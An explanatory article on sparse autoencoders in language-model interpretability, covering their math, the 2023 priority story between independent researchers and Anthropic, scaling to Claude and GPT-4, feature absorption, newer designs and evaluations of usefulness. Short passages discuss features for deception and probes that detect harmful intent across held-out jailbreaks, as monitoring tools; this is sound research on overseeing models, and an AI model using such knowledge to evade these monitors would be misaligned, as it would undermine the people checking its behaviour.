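Arditi and colleagues had to choose refusal in advance, because their method finds the refusal direction by comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones. Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder without choosing a concept first. They train it on millions of activations from ordinary text and get back a long list of directions, many of which stand for a recognisable concept. Researchers outside the frontier labs published the method for language models shortly before Anthropic did in 2023, and the labs then applied it to much larger models.

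### How a sparse autoencoder works

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input. Here the inputs are a language model's activations, and the language model itself stays fixed. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues used, an encoder turns the activation x into a list of feature strengths c, called the code, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from the code:

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

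x̂ = Mᵀc = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + cₙfₙ

The rows of the learned matrix M are the feature directions f₁ to fₙ, each of length one. The encoder measures the activation along each direction and adds the learned offsets in b, which are negative in practice. ReLU then replaces negative results with zero, which discards the weak readings. The decoder adds up the directions, each weighted by its remaining value. The autoencoder usually has more features than the activation has dimensions, because it is meant to undo superposition.

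Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + α(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, called the L1 penalty, is the total feature strength multiplied by α, which the researcher sets.

The three directions at 120 degrees from the first section show why the penalty is necessary. Let f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87), and suppose that only the first concept is active, so that x = (1, 0). The obvious code is (1, 0, 0). But the three directions add up to zero, so adding the same amount t to every strength changes nothing in the reconstruction:

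(1+t)f₁ + tf₂ + tf₃ = f₁ + t(f₁ + f₂ + f₃) = f₁.

Every code of the form (1+t, t, t) rebuilds the activation perfectly. With t = 0.5, for example, the code (1.5, 0.5, 0.5) also gives (1, 0), although it wrongly implies that all three concepts are present. The reconstruction error is zero for all of these codes, but the penalty is 1 + 3t. Strengths can't be negative, so the penalty is lowest at t = 0, which gives the sparse code (1, 0, 0).

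The penalty also makes the autoencoder systematically underestimate how active a feature is. If the autoencoder rebuilds x with strength s on the first feature alone, the total loss is (1 − s)² + αs, which is lowest at s = 1 − α/2. With α = 0.1, that is 0.95 instead of 1. Several later designs try to correct this underestimate.

### From dictionary learning to the interim report

Sparse autoencoders build on sparse dictionary learning, which Bruno Olshausen and David Field introduced in the 1990s to explain how neurons in the brain might represent natural images. Other researchers later applied it to word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words. In 2021, Zeyu Yun, Yubei Chen, Olshausen and Yann LeCun applied it to the residual stream of a 12-layer transformer. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's paper on sparse autoencoders,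 that the 2021 dictionary had fewer features than the stream had dimensions. It could not separate concepts that share dimensions, as superposition suggests they do.

Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition*, from September 2022, made superposition the main reason to try dictionary learning again. It showed that small networks can store more features than they have dimensions if the features are sparse. It proposed building models without superposition, using dictionary learning to recover the features afterwards, or combining the two.

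Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge took up the second option at Conjecture, an AI safety company. In December 2022 they published an interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They generated artificial activations from random directions, with twice as many directions as dimensions and only a few active at a time. They made some features more common than others, and some likely to appear together, to resemble real data. After training an autoencoder, they found the closest learned direction to each true one and averaged the similarities.

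With a suitable penalty, the autoencoder recovered the true directions almost completely, even when it had up to eight times as many features as it needed. This surprised the team, who thought it might reconstruct the data well while learning the wrong directions, as it did when the penalty was too low. Their result showed that a very simple network could recover the directions without the more elaborate algorithms researchers had developed for dictionary learning.

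When the team applied the same method to a six-layer language model, they could not tell whether they had found its features. Sharkey later wrote that they had probably trained the autoencoders too little. They had also divided the penalty by the number of features, which made the right settings harder to find until Logan Smith (credited as Logan Riggs in the later paper) noticed the mistake.

Conjecture had published the unfinished work so that others could build on it, but the code was proprietary. In June 2023, *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* provided an open version of the code and mentioned that Trenton Bricken at Anthropic had also reproduced the result. Smith then applied the method to a six-layer language model and found features including one for the dollar sign in mathematical typesetting. He and Hoagy Cunningham posted their progress on the forums through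 the summer.

### What Cunningham and colleagues found

The resulting paper, written by five authors with Sharkey as supervisor, appeared in September 2023. Besides the affiliations and grants mentioned in the first section, the project had support from several other organizations. The charitable funder Open Philanthropy paid Robert Huben, and MATS supported Cunningham. The cloud company CoreWeave provided computing through EleutherAI, and OpenAI donated credits for using its models.

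They mainly studied the residual streams of two of EleutherAI's open-weight Pythia models, with 70 and 410 million parameters. They trained each autoencoder on 5 to 50 million activations, which took less than an hour on one graphics processor.

To test whether the features made sense, they used an automated method that OpenAI had published earlier that year. They gave GPT-4 five short pieces of text that strongly activated a feature, with the activation strength at each token, and it wrote an explanation. GPT-3.5 then used the explanation to predict the strengths on five other strongly activating pieces and five random ones. The feature's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths, where 1 is perfect and 0 means the explanation was useless. A feature that GPT-4 described as responding to the letter "W" and words beginning with it scored 0.55. Another, described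 as "actions performed by a subject or object", scored −0.11.

They compared 150 features per layer with four alternatives:

- the individual entries of the residual stream, or default basis
- random directions
- principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most
- independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions whose readings are statistically independent

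The autoencoder's features scored far higher than all four in the early layers of the smaller model, but by layer 4 they were about level with ICA. In layer 5, the final layer, they were barely better than the alternatives. The default basis did no better than random directions.

Cunningham and colleagues offered two explanations for the decline. Autoencoders may work less well in later layers, or the scoring method may underrate features in those layers. GPT-4 was given only the text that activates a feature, while features near the end of a network are often easier to understand from the words they make the model predict. For example, one final-layer feature mostly raised the probability of a closing parenthesis. Because the scores can't be used to tell which explanation is right, they are good evidence for the early layers only.

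#### The patching test

Interpretability scores don't show that a model uses a feature, so the team also used activation patching, on the "Bob" and "Vanessa" example from the first section. Instead of swapping a whole activation, they saved the feature strengths from the "Vanessa" run and pasted in only those of a chosen set of features F:

x′ = x + Σ (c̄ⱼ − cⱼ)fⱼ, summed over the features j in F,

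where c̄ⱼ is a feature's strength in the "Vanessa" run and cⱼ its strength in the "Bob" run. They ranked the features with an automatic search over 50 such examples, added them to F one by one, and measured how close the model's predictions came to those of the "Vanessa" run.

At layer 11 of the larger model, they needed to patch fewer features than PCA components to get equally close to the target output, and made smaller changes to the activation. An autoencoder trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage, which suggests that sparsity was responsible. But too strong a penalty limited how close they could get, because the features then left out more of the activation. Although the test covered only one simple task, it is the paper's best evidence that the model uses these directions.

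The reconstructions were far from perfect. Replacing the stream at layer 2 of the smaller model with its reconstruction raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40. Perplexity measures uncertainty about the next token, so this is roughly like going from 25 equally likely choices to 40. The method also worked poorly on feed-forward layers, where many features never activated.

### How Anthropic's paper compared

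Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* weeks later, on 4 October 2023. Bricken and colleagues studied the harder target, the feed-forward layer, but in a much smaller, one-layer network.

| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 5 | 24 |
| Language model | Two Pythia models, with 70 and 410 million parameters | One-layer transformers trained for the study |
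| Activations studied | Mainly the residual stream | Feed-forward layer with 512 neurons |
| Training data | 5 to 50 million activations | 8 billion activations |
| Features per dimension | 0.5 to 8 | 1 to 256 |
| Interpretability scores from | Language models | Language models and a human |

Cunningham and colleagues' autoencoder used the same matrix to detect features and to rebuild the activation, while Anthropic's learned a separate matrix for each job. Anthropic's choice seems to have been better. When Neel Nanda trained his own autoencoder on another one-layer model, the direction that detected a feature and the direction that rebuilt it had a median cosine similarity of only 0.5. Anthropic's team also periodically reset features that had stopped activating, so that they matched activations the autoencoder rebuilt badly.

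Anthropic's evidence was more thorough. One author rated features and neurons on a 14-point scale without knowing which was which. The median feature scored 12, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not guess what it represented. The team also studied a few features closely. Arabic script made up 0.13 percent of the training text but 81 percent of the tokens on which one feature was active, and 98 percent of those on which it was strongly active. No single neuron matched this feature.

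Nobody would have thought to look for some of the features. An autoencoder with 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. An autoencoder with 4,096 features had three. One responded more strongly to letters and another to digits. The third puzzled the team until they noticed that it responded to base64 that encodes ordinary text.

Bricken and colleagues found similar features in a second network with a different random starting point. The typical feature had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest match there, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Replacing the layer's activations with reconstructions from the main autoencoder kept 79 percent of the layer's contribution to prediction.

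As a check, they also trained an autoencoder on a network with shuffled weights, and they could make little sense of the result apart from features for single tokens. That control is less reassuring now, because *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) found broadly similar quality scores for random and trained transformers.

The independent paper had an important advantage over Anthropic's because it studied multilayer transformers. Anthropic's paper studied a one-layer network, which is so simple that the results might not carry over to ordinary language models. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged this and wrote that other researchers' results on multilayer transformers made them more confident.

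### Who came first

Independent researchers were the first to publish results from sparse autoencoders, on artificial data in December 2022 and on language-model features in the summer of 2023. Anthropic had suggested the general approach before both publications and says it was exploring sparse autoencoders in parallel.

Each team acknowledged the other's work. Cunningham's team cited *Toy Models of Superposition* for the hypothesis, wrote that Sharkey's report had motivated them and thanked Anthropic's Adam Jermyn for feedback. Bricken's team described the Cunningham paper as a parallel investigation by colleagues and thanked four of its five authors for comments. They wrote that Sharkey and his co-authors "deserve credit for focusing on dictionary learning and especially the sparse autoencoder approach", which had been only one of several options for Anthropic.

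A member of the independent team wrote in *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* (October 2023) that both groups had followed Sharkey's lead, though he did not know how directly Sharkey had inspired Anthropic. He thought both groups had been pleasantly surprised to learn of each other's work, which he regarded as a form of replication.

Sharkey later estimated that the interim report had sped up this line of research by 0.1 to 4 months. He has an interest in the answer, but the estimate is modest and fits the evidence. Anthropic had the idea, the staff and the computing power, and would very probably have arrived at sparse autoencoders on its own. The outsiders contributed an early demonstration that the simplest version worked and a test on real multilayer models.

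Later researchers have generally credited both papers, but the smaller one, by Cunningham and colleagues, has been easier to overlook. A reviewer on LessWrong got the order of events wrong, then corrected it after Sharkey pointed out that neither his report nor the Cunningham paper could be a reproduction of Anthropic's. The Cunningham paper is also cited under two names, because the version presented in 2024 at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, listed Huben first. Some researchers therefore cite it as "Huben et al.", and *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) cites both versions as if they were separate works.

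Anthropic published its own paper on its website. The forum post *EIS XIII* (2024) complains that the company oversells its interpretability results, avoids peer review and promotes each paper heavily.

### Scaling up to Claude and GPT-4

Conjecture had warned in 2022 that extracting the features of a large model might cost more than training it. After their own results, Bricken and colleagues wrote that much of the remaining work was now engineering and scaling, which suited the frontier labs, Anthropic in particular. In April 2024, Anthropic (2024) estimated that there were perhaps 50 full-time jobs in mechanistic interpretability worldwide, and its own team had 17 people.

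In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was selling at the time. Cunningham, who had joined the company, was one of the authors. The group chose the residual stream, as the independent team had, partly because it is smaller than the feed-forward layer and so takes less compute to study. They trained three autoencoders at the middle layer, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations.

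Many of the features were abstract. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images, although the team had trained the autoencoder only on text. Others responded to deception, flattery or security flaws in code. When the team raised or lowered a feature's strength, the model's behaviour often changed to match.

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, by a member of one of the 2023 teams, calls Anthropic's autoencoder design almost identical to what both groups had used eight months earlier. The post also objects to the name "Golden Gate Bridge feature" because, by its author's rough reading of a graph, only the strongest activations, fewer than 10 percent of the total, are about the bridge.

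Larger autoencoders also wasted a larger share of their capacity. About 2 percent of the features in the smallest one never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with 35 percent in the middle one and 65 percent in the largest, which had about 12 million working features out of 34 million.

OpenAI made more progress on this problem. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, first released in 2024, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens, and only 7 percent of the features were inactive. To keep features active, they started training with matching encoder and decoder directions and added a term to the objective that trained inactive features to reduce the remaining error. They also replaced the L1 penalty with a rule that keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features. Leo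 Gao, the lead author, had co-founded EleutherAI.

To measure how much information the autoencoder lost, Gao and colleagues substituted its reconstructions into GPT-4, a more telling test than the share of variance. The model then predicted text only about as well as one trained with 10 percent of the computing power used to train GPT-4. They also found that larger language models need larger autoencoders to reach the same accuracy. Templeton and colleagues thought they had probably found orders of magnitude fewer features than Claude 3 Sonnet contains, and that finding all of them in every layer would take much more computing power than training the model had.

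Few outside researchers could have paid for work on this scale, and nobody outside the companies could download Claude or GPT-4. But OpenAI released its code and a set of autoencoders for a small GPT-2 model, and in 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large collection of autoencoders for its open-weight Gemma 2 models. Independent researchers and fellows could then test sparse autoencoders without training their own. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes how some of the results that followed led researchers to doubt the method's usefulness.

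## Flaws that fellows found in sparse autoencoders, and the redesigns

In September 2024, a team at LASR Labs in London used Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope autoencoders to show that a feature that seems to represent one clear concept can stay inactive on some inputs where that concept is present.

### Feature absorption

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied a concept that is easy to check, the first letter of a word. They prompted Gemma 2 2B with examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a word whose first letter it had to supply, and recorded its activations at that word. They trained a linear probe for each letter and looked for the autoencoder feature that best matched each probe.

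In one autoencoder with about 16,000 features, feature 6510 looked like a detector for words that start with S. It activated on most of them but not on "short", although a probe still detected the S and the model could spell the word. Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", was active instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But it activated about five times as strongly on "short" as feature 6510 does on other S words, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the activation.

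Deleting feature 1085, the "short" feature, hurt the model's spelling of "short" far more than deleting any other feature. When the team first removed the part of feature 1085 that lay along the probe's direction, deleting the rest had no significant effect. The "short" feature had therefore replaced the "starts with S" feature for this one word, an effect the team calls feature absorption.

The sparsity penalty causes a "starts with S" feature to stay inactive on a word like "short". Suppose "starts with S" is the direction (1, 0) and everything else about "short" is (0, 1), so the word's activation is (1, 1). An autoencoder with one feature for each direction rebuilds this with strengths of 1 and 1, for an L1 penalty of 2. If the "short" feature points along (0.71, 0.71) instead, it can rebuild (1, 1) with a strength of 1.41 while the "starts with S" feature stays inactive, for a penalty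 of 1.41. The reconstruction is equally good and the penalty is lower, so training favours the second solution.

This can happen whenever a specific concept always comes with a more general one. The team confirmed it on artificial data with four known features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently. When the team made one feature appear only alongside another, more general feature, the general feature's detector switched off whenever the specific feature was present.

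They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including some they trained on Qwen and Llama models. It was more common in larger and sparser autoencoders. Their measure probably undercounts absorption, because it includes only cases where the main features are completely inactive and a single other feature dominates. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention has moved the information about the letter to another token.

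The first letter of a word matters little in itself, but an auditor might search transcripts for a feature that seems to represent deception. The search would miss any kinds of deception that more specific features had absorbed.

### Feature splitting and the search for one true list

Bricken and colleagues had already seen a related effect, feature splitting, in the base64 features they found in 2023. As an autoencoder gets larger, one broad feature can become several narrow ones. In one Gemma Scope autoencoder, "starts with L" had become two features, one for the capital letter and one for the lowercase. Splitting is often harmless, because a researcher who finds both features can combine them.

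But it raises the question of which autoencoder size gives the right list of features. Bricken and colleagues had conjectured that a large enough autoencoder might find a model's true features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). The joint first authors were Patrick Leask of Durham University and Bart Bussmann, an independent researcher.

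To test completeness, they trained eight autoencoders on GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and inserted features from a larger one into a smaller one. A feature that improved the reconstruction had added new information, while one that made it worse duplicated information the smaller autoencoder already represented. Features with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every feature in the smaller autoencoder tended to improve the reconstruction. The 1,536-feature autoencoder had 657 of these compared with the 768-feature one, including a feature for the phrase "make sure". Smaller autoencoders therefore miss some concepts altogether.

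To test whether features are atomic, they trained a second autoencoder, called a meta-SAE, on the feature directions of the first. It described 49,152 directions using 2,304 more basic ones, about four for each. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into features for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

Given descriptions of these parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct feature from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The parts also resembled the features of an ordinary autoencoder about the same size as the meta-SAE. But the meta-SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance, so the parts leave out much of each feature.

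Sparsity explains this result too. If a network represents three colours and three shapes, six features are enough to describe every coloured shape, but each shape needs two of them. With nine features, one for each combination, such as "blue square", each shape needs only one, so training for sparsity favours the nine when the autoencoder has room for them. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size is correct and that researchers should choose the size that suits their task. They studied only two language models and no very large autoencoders, but a larger autoencoder would have even more room for such combinations.

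### BatchTopK and the labs' designs

Other researchers were working on a different problem: the L1 penalty makes sparse autoencoders underestimate how active a feature is. Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published three solutions by mid-2024. Google DeepMind's Gated design calculates separately whether a feature is active and how strongly. Its JumpReLU design gives each feature a learned threshold, sets activations below it to zero and leaves those above it unchanged. OpenAI's TopK design keeps only the k most active features for each token.

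TopK lets developers set the number of active features directly, but it uses the same number for every token, however much information the token carries. JumpReLU lets the number vary from token to token, but developers have to train several versions with different penalties to get the average they want.

*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024), a MATS project, combined the advantages of both. BatchTopK keeps the n × k strongest features across a batch of n tokens. Suppose k is 2 and the feature strengths are (9, 7, 6, 1) for one token and (5, 2, 1, 0) for another. TopK keeps 9 and 7 for the first token and 5 and 2 for the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest overall (9, 7, 6 and 5), so the first token gets three features and the second gets one.

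After training, a token's features shouldn't depend on which other tokens happen to be in the batch. The team therefore replaces the batch rule with a fixed threshold,

θ = the average, over many batches, of the smallest strength that the rule kept.

The finished autoencoder works like JumpReLU with one threshold shared by all features.

On GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK generally reconstructed activations better than TopK at the same average sparsity. BatchTopK used a single feature on some tokens and more than 80 on others. It beat JumpReLU on every measure for GPT-2 Small. For Gemma, it also had a lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU, but it preserved the model's predictions better only in the sparsest setting. The team did not test whether the features were easy to interpret.

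BatchTopK still rewards sparsity, so it doesn't prevent absorption. More training doesn't prevent it either. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in one series of BatchTopK autoencoders trained on Qwen3-8B, the absorbed fraction rose from about 3 percent with 5 million training tokens to 12 percent with 500 million.

### Matryoshka autoencoders

The most promising remedy for absorption takes its name from Russian nesting dolls. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025), the features are in a fixed order, and the first 2,048 must rebuild the activation without help from the rest. So must the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and finally all 65,536. The loss is

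L(x) = Σ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖² + αL_aux,

where the sum runs over the five sizes m and x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m features. L_aux is OpenAI's extra term for keeping features from becoming permanently inactive. BatchTopK controls the sparsity, so the loss has no L1 penalty.

In the "short" example, suppose that "starts with S" is among the early features and "short" comes later. If both are active, the early features rebuild (1, 0) out of (1, 1), for a squared error of 1. If "short" has absorbed the S, the early features rebuild nothing, for an error of 2. The full set has no error in either case, so the total loss is 1 without absorption and 2 with it, and training no longer favors absorption. This protects a general feature only from features in later groups. If both features are in the same group, every reconstruction includes both or neither, and training favors absorption as much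 as before.

On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 40 active features, the Matryoshka autoencoder had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK alone. It needed one feature for each first letter instead of three. In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary autoencoder's feature for female words did not activate on "Lily" because a separate "Lily" feature activated instead. The Matryoshka version also had a "Lily" feature, but its feature for female names covered all of them, including "Lily".

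The nested design makes reconstruction slightly worse, explaining 70 percent of the variance instead of 72, and takes about 50 percent longer to train. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting also doesn't guarantee the same useful features will reappear in another training run or at another level of sparsity.

Lightspeed Grants and AI Safety Support funded the work. Neel Nanda is the last author of both this paper and the BatchTopK paper. Neither lists an affiliation for him, but he works at Google DeepMind, so these designs were not entirely the work of outsiders.

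### SAEBench and its own flaws

Developers had mostly judged new designs by how well they rebuild activations at a given sparsity. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, argue that this can be misleading. In theory, an infinitely large autoencoder could have a separate feature for every possible activation. It would be perfectly accurate and as sparse as possible, but it would explain nothing. Their MATS project, led by the independent researchers Adam Karvonen and Can Rager, tested more than 200 autoencoders in eight ways:

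- how much of the language model's accuracy survives when the reconstruction replaces the activation
- how well a language model can predict from a feature's description which texts activate it
- how well one or a few features detect a labelled concept, such as a profession (sparse probing)
- how often absorption occurs
- whether changing features can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering another, such as its language (RAVEL)
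- whether deleting features can remove knowledge of biology without harming other knowledge
- whether deleting gender features stops a biased classifier from using gender to guess a profession (spurious correlation removal, or SCR)
- whether deleting the features for one category harms only the classifier for that category (targeted probe perturbation, or TPP)

The table ranks the seven designs by reconstruction when fewer than 100 features are active.

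| Design | Origin | How it keeps few features active | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | MATS project | Strongest n × k in a batch | 1 |
| TopK | OpenAI | Strongest k for each token | 2 |
| JumpReLU | Google DeepMind | Learned threshold for each feature | 3 |
| Gated | Google DeepMind | Separate on/off calculation | 4 |
| Matryoshka | Independent researchers | BatchTopK with nested dictionaries | 5 |
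| P-annealing | Independent and university researchers | Penalty that changes during training | 6 |
| ReLU | The original 2023 design | L1 penalty | 7 |

Matryoshka is only fifth here, but with 40 to 200 active features it was the best design on five of the eight tests: absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. As autoencoders got larger, the other designs rebuilt activations more accurately but became worse at separating concepts, while Matryoshka generally improved. Its advantage disappeared above 200 active features, and it did not lead on SCR on the much smaller Pythia-160M model.

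David Chanin, who led the absorption study and also worked on SAEBench, later found serious problems with two of those tests, SCR and TPP. For *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), he trained 35 autoencoders on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. A perfect autoencoder, which he built directly from those features, scored lower on SCR than 11 of the trained ones. At its standard setting, TPP had almost no correlation with how well an autoencoder had recovered the true features. When the tests deleted 500 features, scores on both fell as training went on, as if training made the autoencoders worse.

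Chanin recommends abandoning the SCR and TPP tests. The most reliable test was a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of five, but even it had difficulty distinguishing similar autoencoders. He trained four variants of the Matryoshka design three times each, and on several tests a different variant scored best in each round of training. Many small improvements reported in this field may therefore be noise.

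The case for Matryoshka is weaker without SCR and TPP, but it still holds. Chanin did not audit the absorption test, but the difference between 0.05 and 0.49 is large, and Bussmann and colleagues saw the same effect on artificial data where they knew the right answer.

### Who adopted the new designs

The most prominent user of the Matryoshka loss is Google DeepMind. On 19 December 2025 it announced *Gemma Scope 2*, a collection of autoencoders and related tools for every layer of its Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The team wrote in its forum post, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, that it trained the autoencoders with a version of the Matryoshka loss to reduce absorption. The autoencoders use JumpReLU rather than BatchTopK.

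Nanda is also an author of the technical report, so the two projects were directly connected. *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (2025) lists as an open question whether Matryoshka autoencoders help with feature splitting. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues write in it that they are now less excited about basic research into new autoencoder designs than about using autoencoders for practical tasks.

Groups with no such connection have also adopted the designs. The start-up Raft Bioworks used BatchTopK in *VFUSE* (2026), which looks for features of harmful proteins, such as a viper neurotoxin. *Mind the Tail* (2026) uses the Matryoshka loss for every autoencoder it trains on a vision model, and *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses BatchTopK throughout. The Chinese release *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which covers seven Qwen models, sets a top-k limit of 50 or 100 features, an approach closer to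 OpenAI's.

### One set of features for a whole turn

Even a perfect autoencoder would produce too much to read. If 50 features are active on each token, a reply of 500 tokens has 25,000 feature activations, many of them about grammar or particular words. Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson tried to reduce that number in an Anthropic Fellows Program project, described in the June 2026 issue of *Circuits Updates*. They average the residual stream over all the tokens in a conversation turn and train an autoencoder on the averages, so the same reply would have only 50 active features. Persona vectors, which also come from averaged activations, helped inspire the idea.

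In one example, a user asked a chatbot for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and it answered 95. The team studied this exchange with both kinds of autoencoder, trained on activations from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. The ordinary autoencoder's strongest features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged feature represented incorrect answers to number puzzles. Turn averaging also worked on turns 150 times longer than the average turn in training.

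Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared the two kinds of feature on a larger set of turns. It picked the right turn out of ten 74 percent of the time using turn-averaged features and 95 percent of the time using ordinary ones, which often contain exact words from the text. However, 77 percent of the time it judged that the turn-averaged features described a turn more completely. Anthropic presents the results as preliminary, but they suggest that turn-averaged features could help an auditor decide which conversations to read closely.

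## Whether sparse autoencoders turned out to be useful

The redesigns improved sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on tests designed for them, but those tests don't show whether SAEs help with jobs that people already do in other ways. In 2025 several teams compared SAEs with simpler tools on such jobs, and the simpler tools usually did better. In one comparison, AxBench, plain prompting steered models far better than SAE features did.

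### SAE features against plain probes

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tests SAEs on probing because probes have practical uses and SAEs ought to help with them. An ordinary linear probe weighs every number in an activation, so with few examples it can fit coincidences. A probe that weighs only a few meaningful SAE features should be less prone to this. The two lead researchers were at MIT and did the work in MATS, with Neel Nanda as senior author.

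"Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful? A Case Study in Sparse Probing" used 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether a name belongs to a basketball player. For each text, the researchers recorded Gemma 2 9B's activation at the last token and ran it through a Gemma Scope autoencoder. They kept the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, and trained a probe on those alone. They compared this probe with five standard methods trained on the raw activations, including logistic regression, the usual way to fit a linear probe.

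The team imitated a practitioner who tries every available probe on a validation set, picks the best and applies it to new data. Training many SAE probes and reporting only the best would have made the method look better than it was. They compared a practitioner who could choose SAE probes with one who couldn't. With plenty of balanced data, the first picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets and did slightly worse on average than the second.

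The team had expected SAEs to help most when data was poor, so they cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, and flipped up to half of the labels. None of these changes gave SAE probes a meaningful advantage. On eight further datasets, where the test texts were of a different kind from the training texts, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression. For example, one feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, scoring 0.99 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. When the team translated the prompts into French, the score fell to 0.64 because the feature did not respond to the French phrase.

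Anthropic reported in 2024 that sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes slightly beat ordinary ones, but it tested them on a single dataset. Its SAE probes used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, not just its value at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues also used the highest values, the share of datasets where SAE probes won rose from 2.2 to 19.6 percent. They then gave the ordinary probes a better way to combine tokens, a learned weighted average, and the share fell to 8.7 percent.

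SAEs seemed more useful for finding errors in datasets. One feature that responds to ungrammatical text often didn't match the labels in CoLA, a standard collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Three language models, voting on a sample of 1,000, judged 25 percent of the labels wrong. In another dataset, which mixed human and AI-written text, the best feature responded mostly to punctuation, because the AI texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. But the team also found the same problems in both datasets using logistic regression. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, a forum post about the project, the researchers write that this pattern repeated throughout, and that it was discouraging because they had really wanted SAEs to win.

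### Google DeepMind's change of mind

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, whose team had built Gemma Scope, reported a similar result on a task closer to safety work. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. The training prompts included some jailbreaks. The test prompts came from different datasets and used jailbreaks that were not in the training set. Both sets also contained harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction.

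An ordinary linear probe detected harmful intent almost perfectly, even on the new jailbreaks. A probe that used a single SAE feature could not even fit the training data. With about 20 features, it did well on prompts like those in training but clearly worse on the new ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. Ordinary probes trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the original activations also did significantly worse on the new prompts, so the autoencoder had lost some of the information about harmful intent.

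The team found one use for the features, which helped them notice that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting. They fixed this before running the comparison, and the fix may have helped the ordinary probes. They decided to put less effort into basic SAE research and wrote that the field had probably over-invested in it, citing AxBench, the work of Kantamneni and colleagues, and a failed attempt to remove dangerous knowledge from models by adjusting features. But they did not call the method useless, and nine months later Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2.

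Sam Marks, who had worked on SAEs and on the auditing game described below, argued in comments on the report that the probing tests measured the wrong thing. Marks said that even an autoencoder that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not produce probes that generalise better. A member of the DeepMind team replied that people care about detecting harmful intent, and that a large gap suggests the features don't match the right concepts. Both points seem right. A failed probe removes one of the main practical reasons for wanting the features, though it doesn't show that they are wrong.

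### What goes missing in the reconstruction

The lost information also hurts a model's performance when the reconstruction replaces the original activation. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a thread of short posts on LessWrong, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs into the residual stream usually makes a model about as good as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. OpenAI's measurement on GPT-4 was in the same range, at 10 percent. Studying how features in different layers interact requires several SAEs at once, which could make the damage worse. Bushnaq worked at Apollo Research, so this criticism also came from outside the labs.

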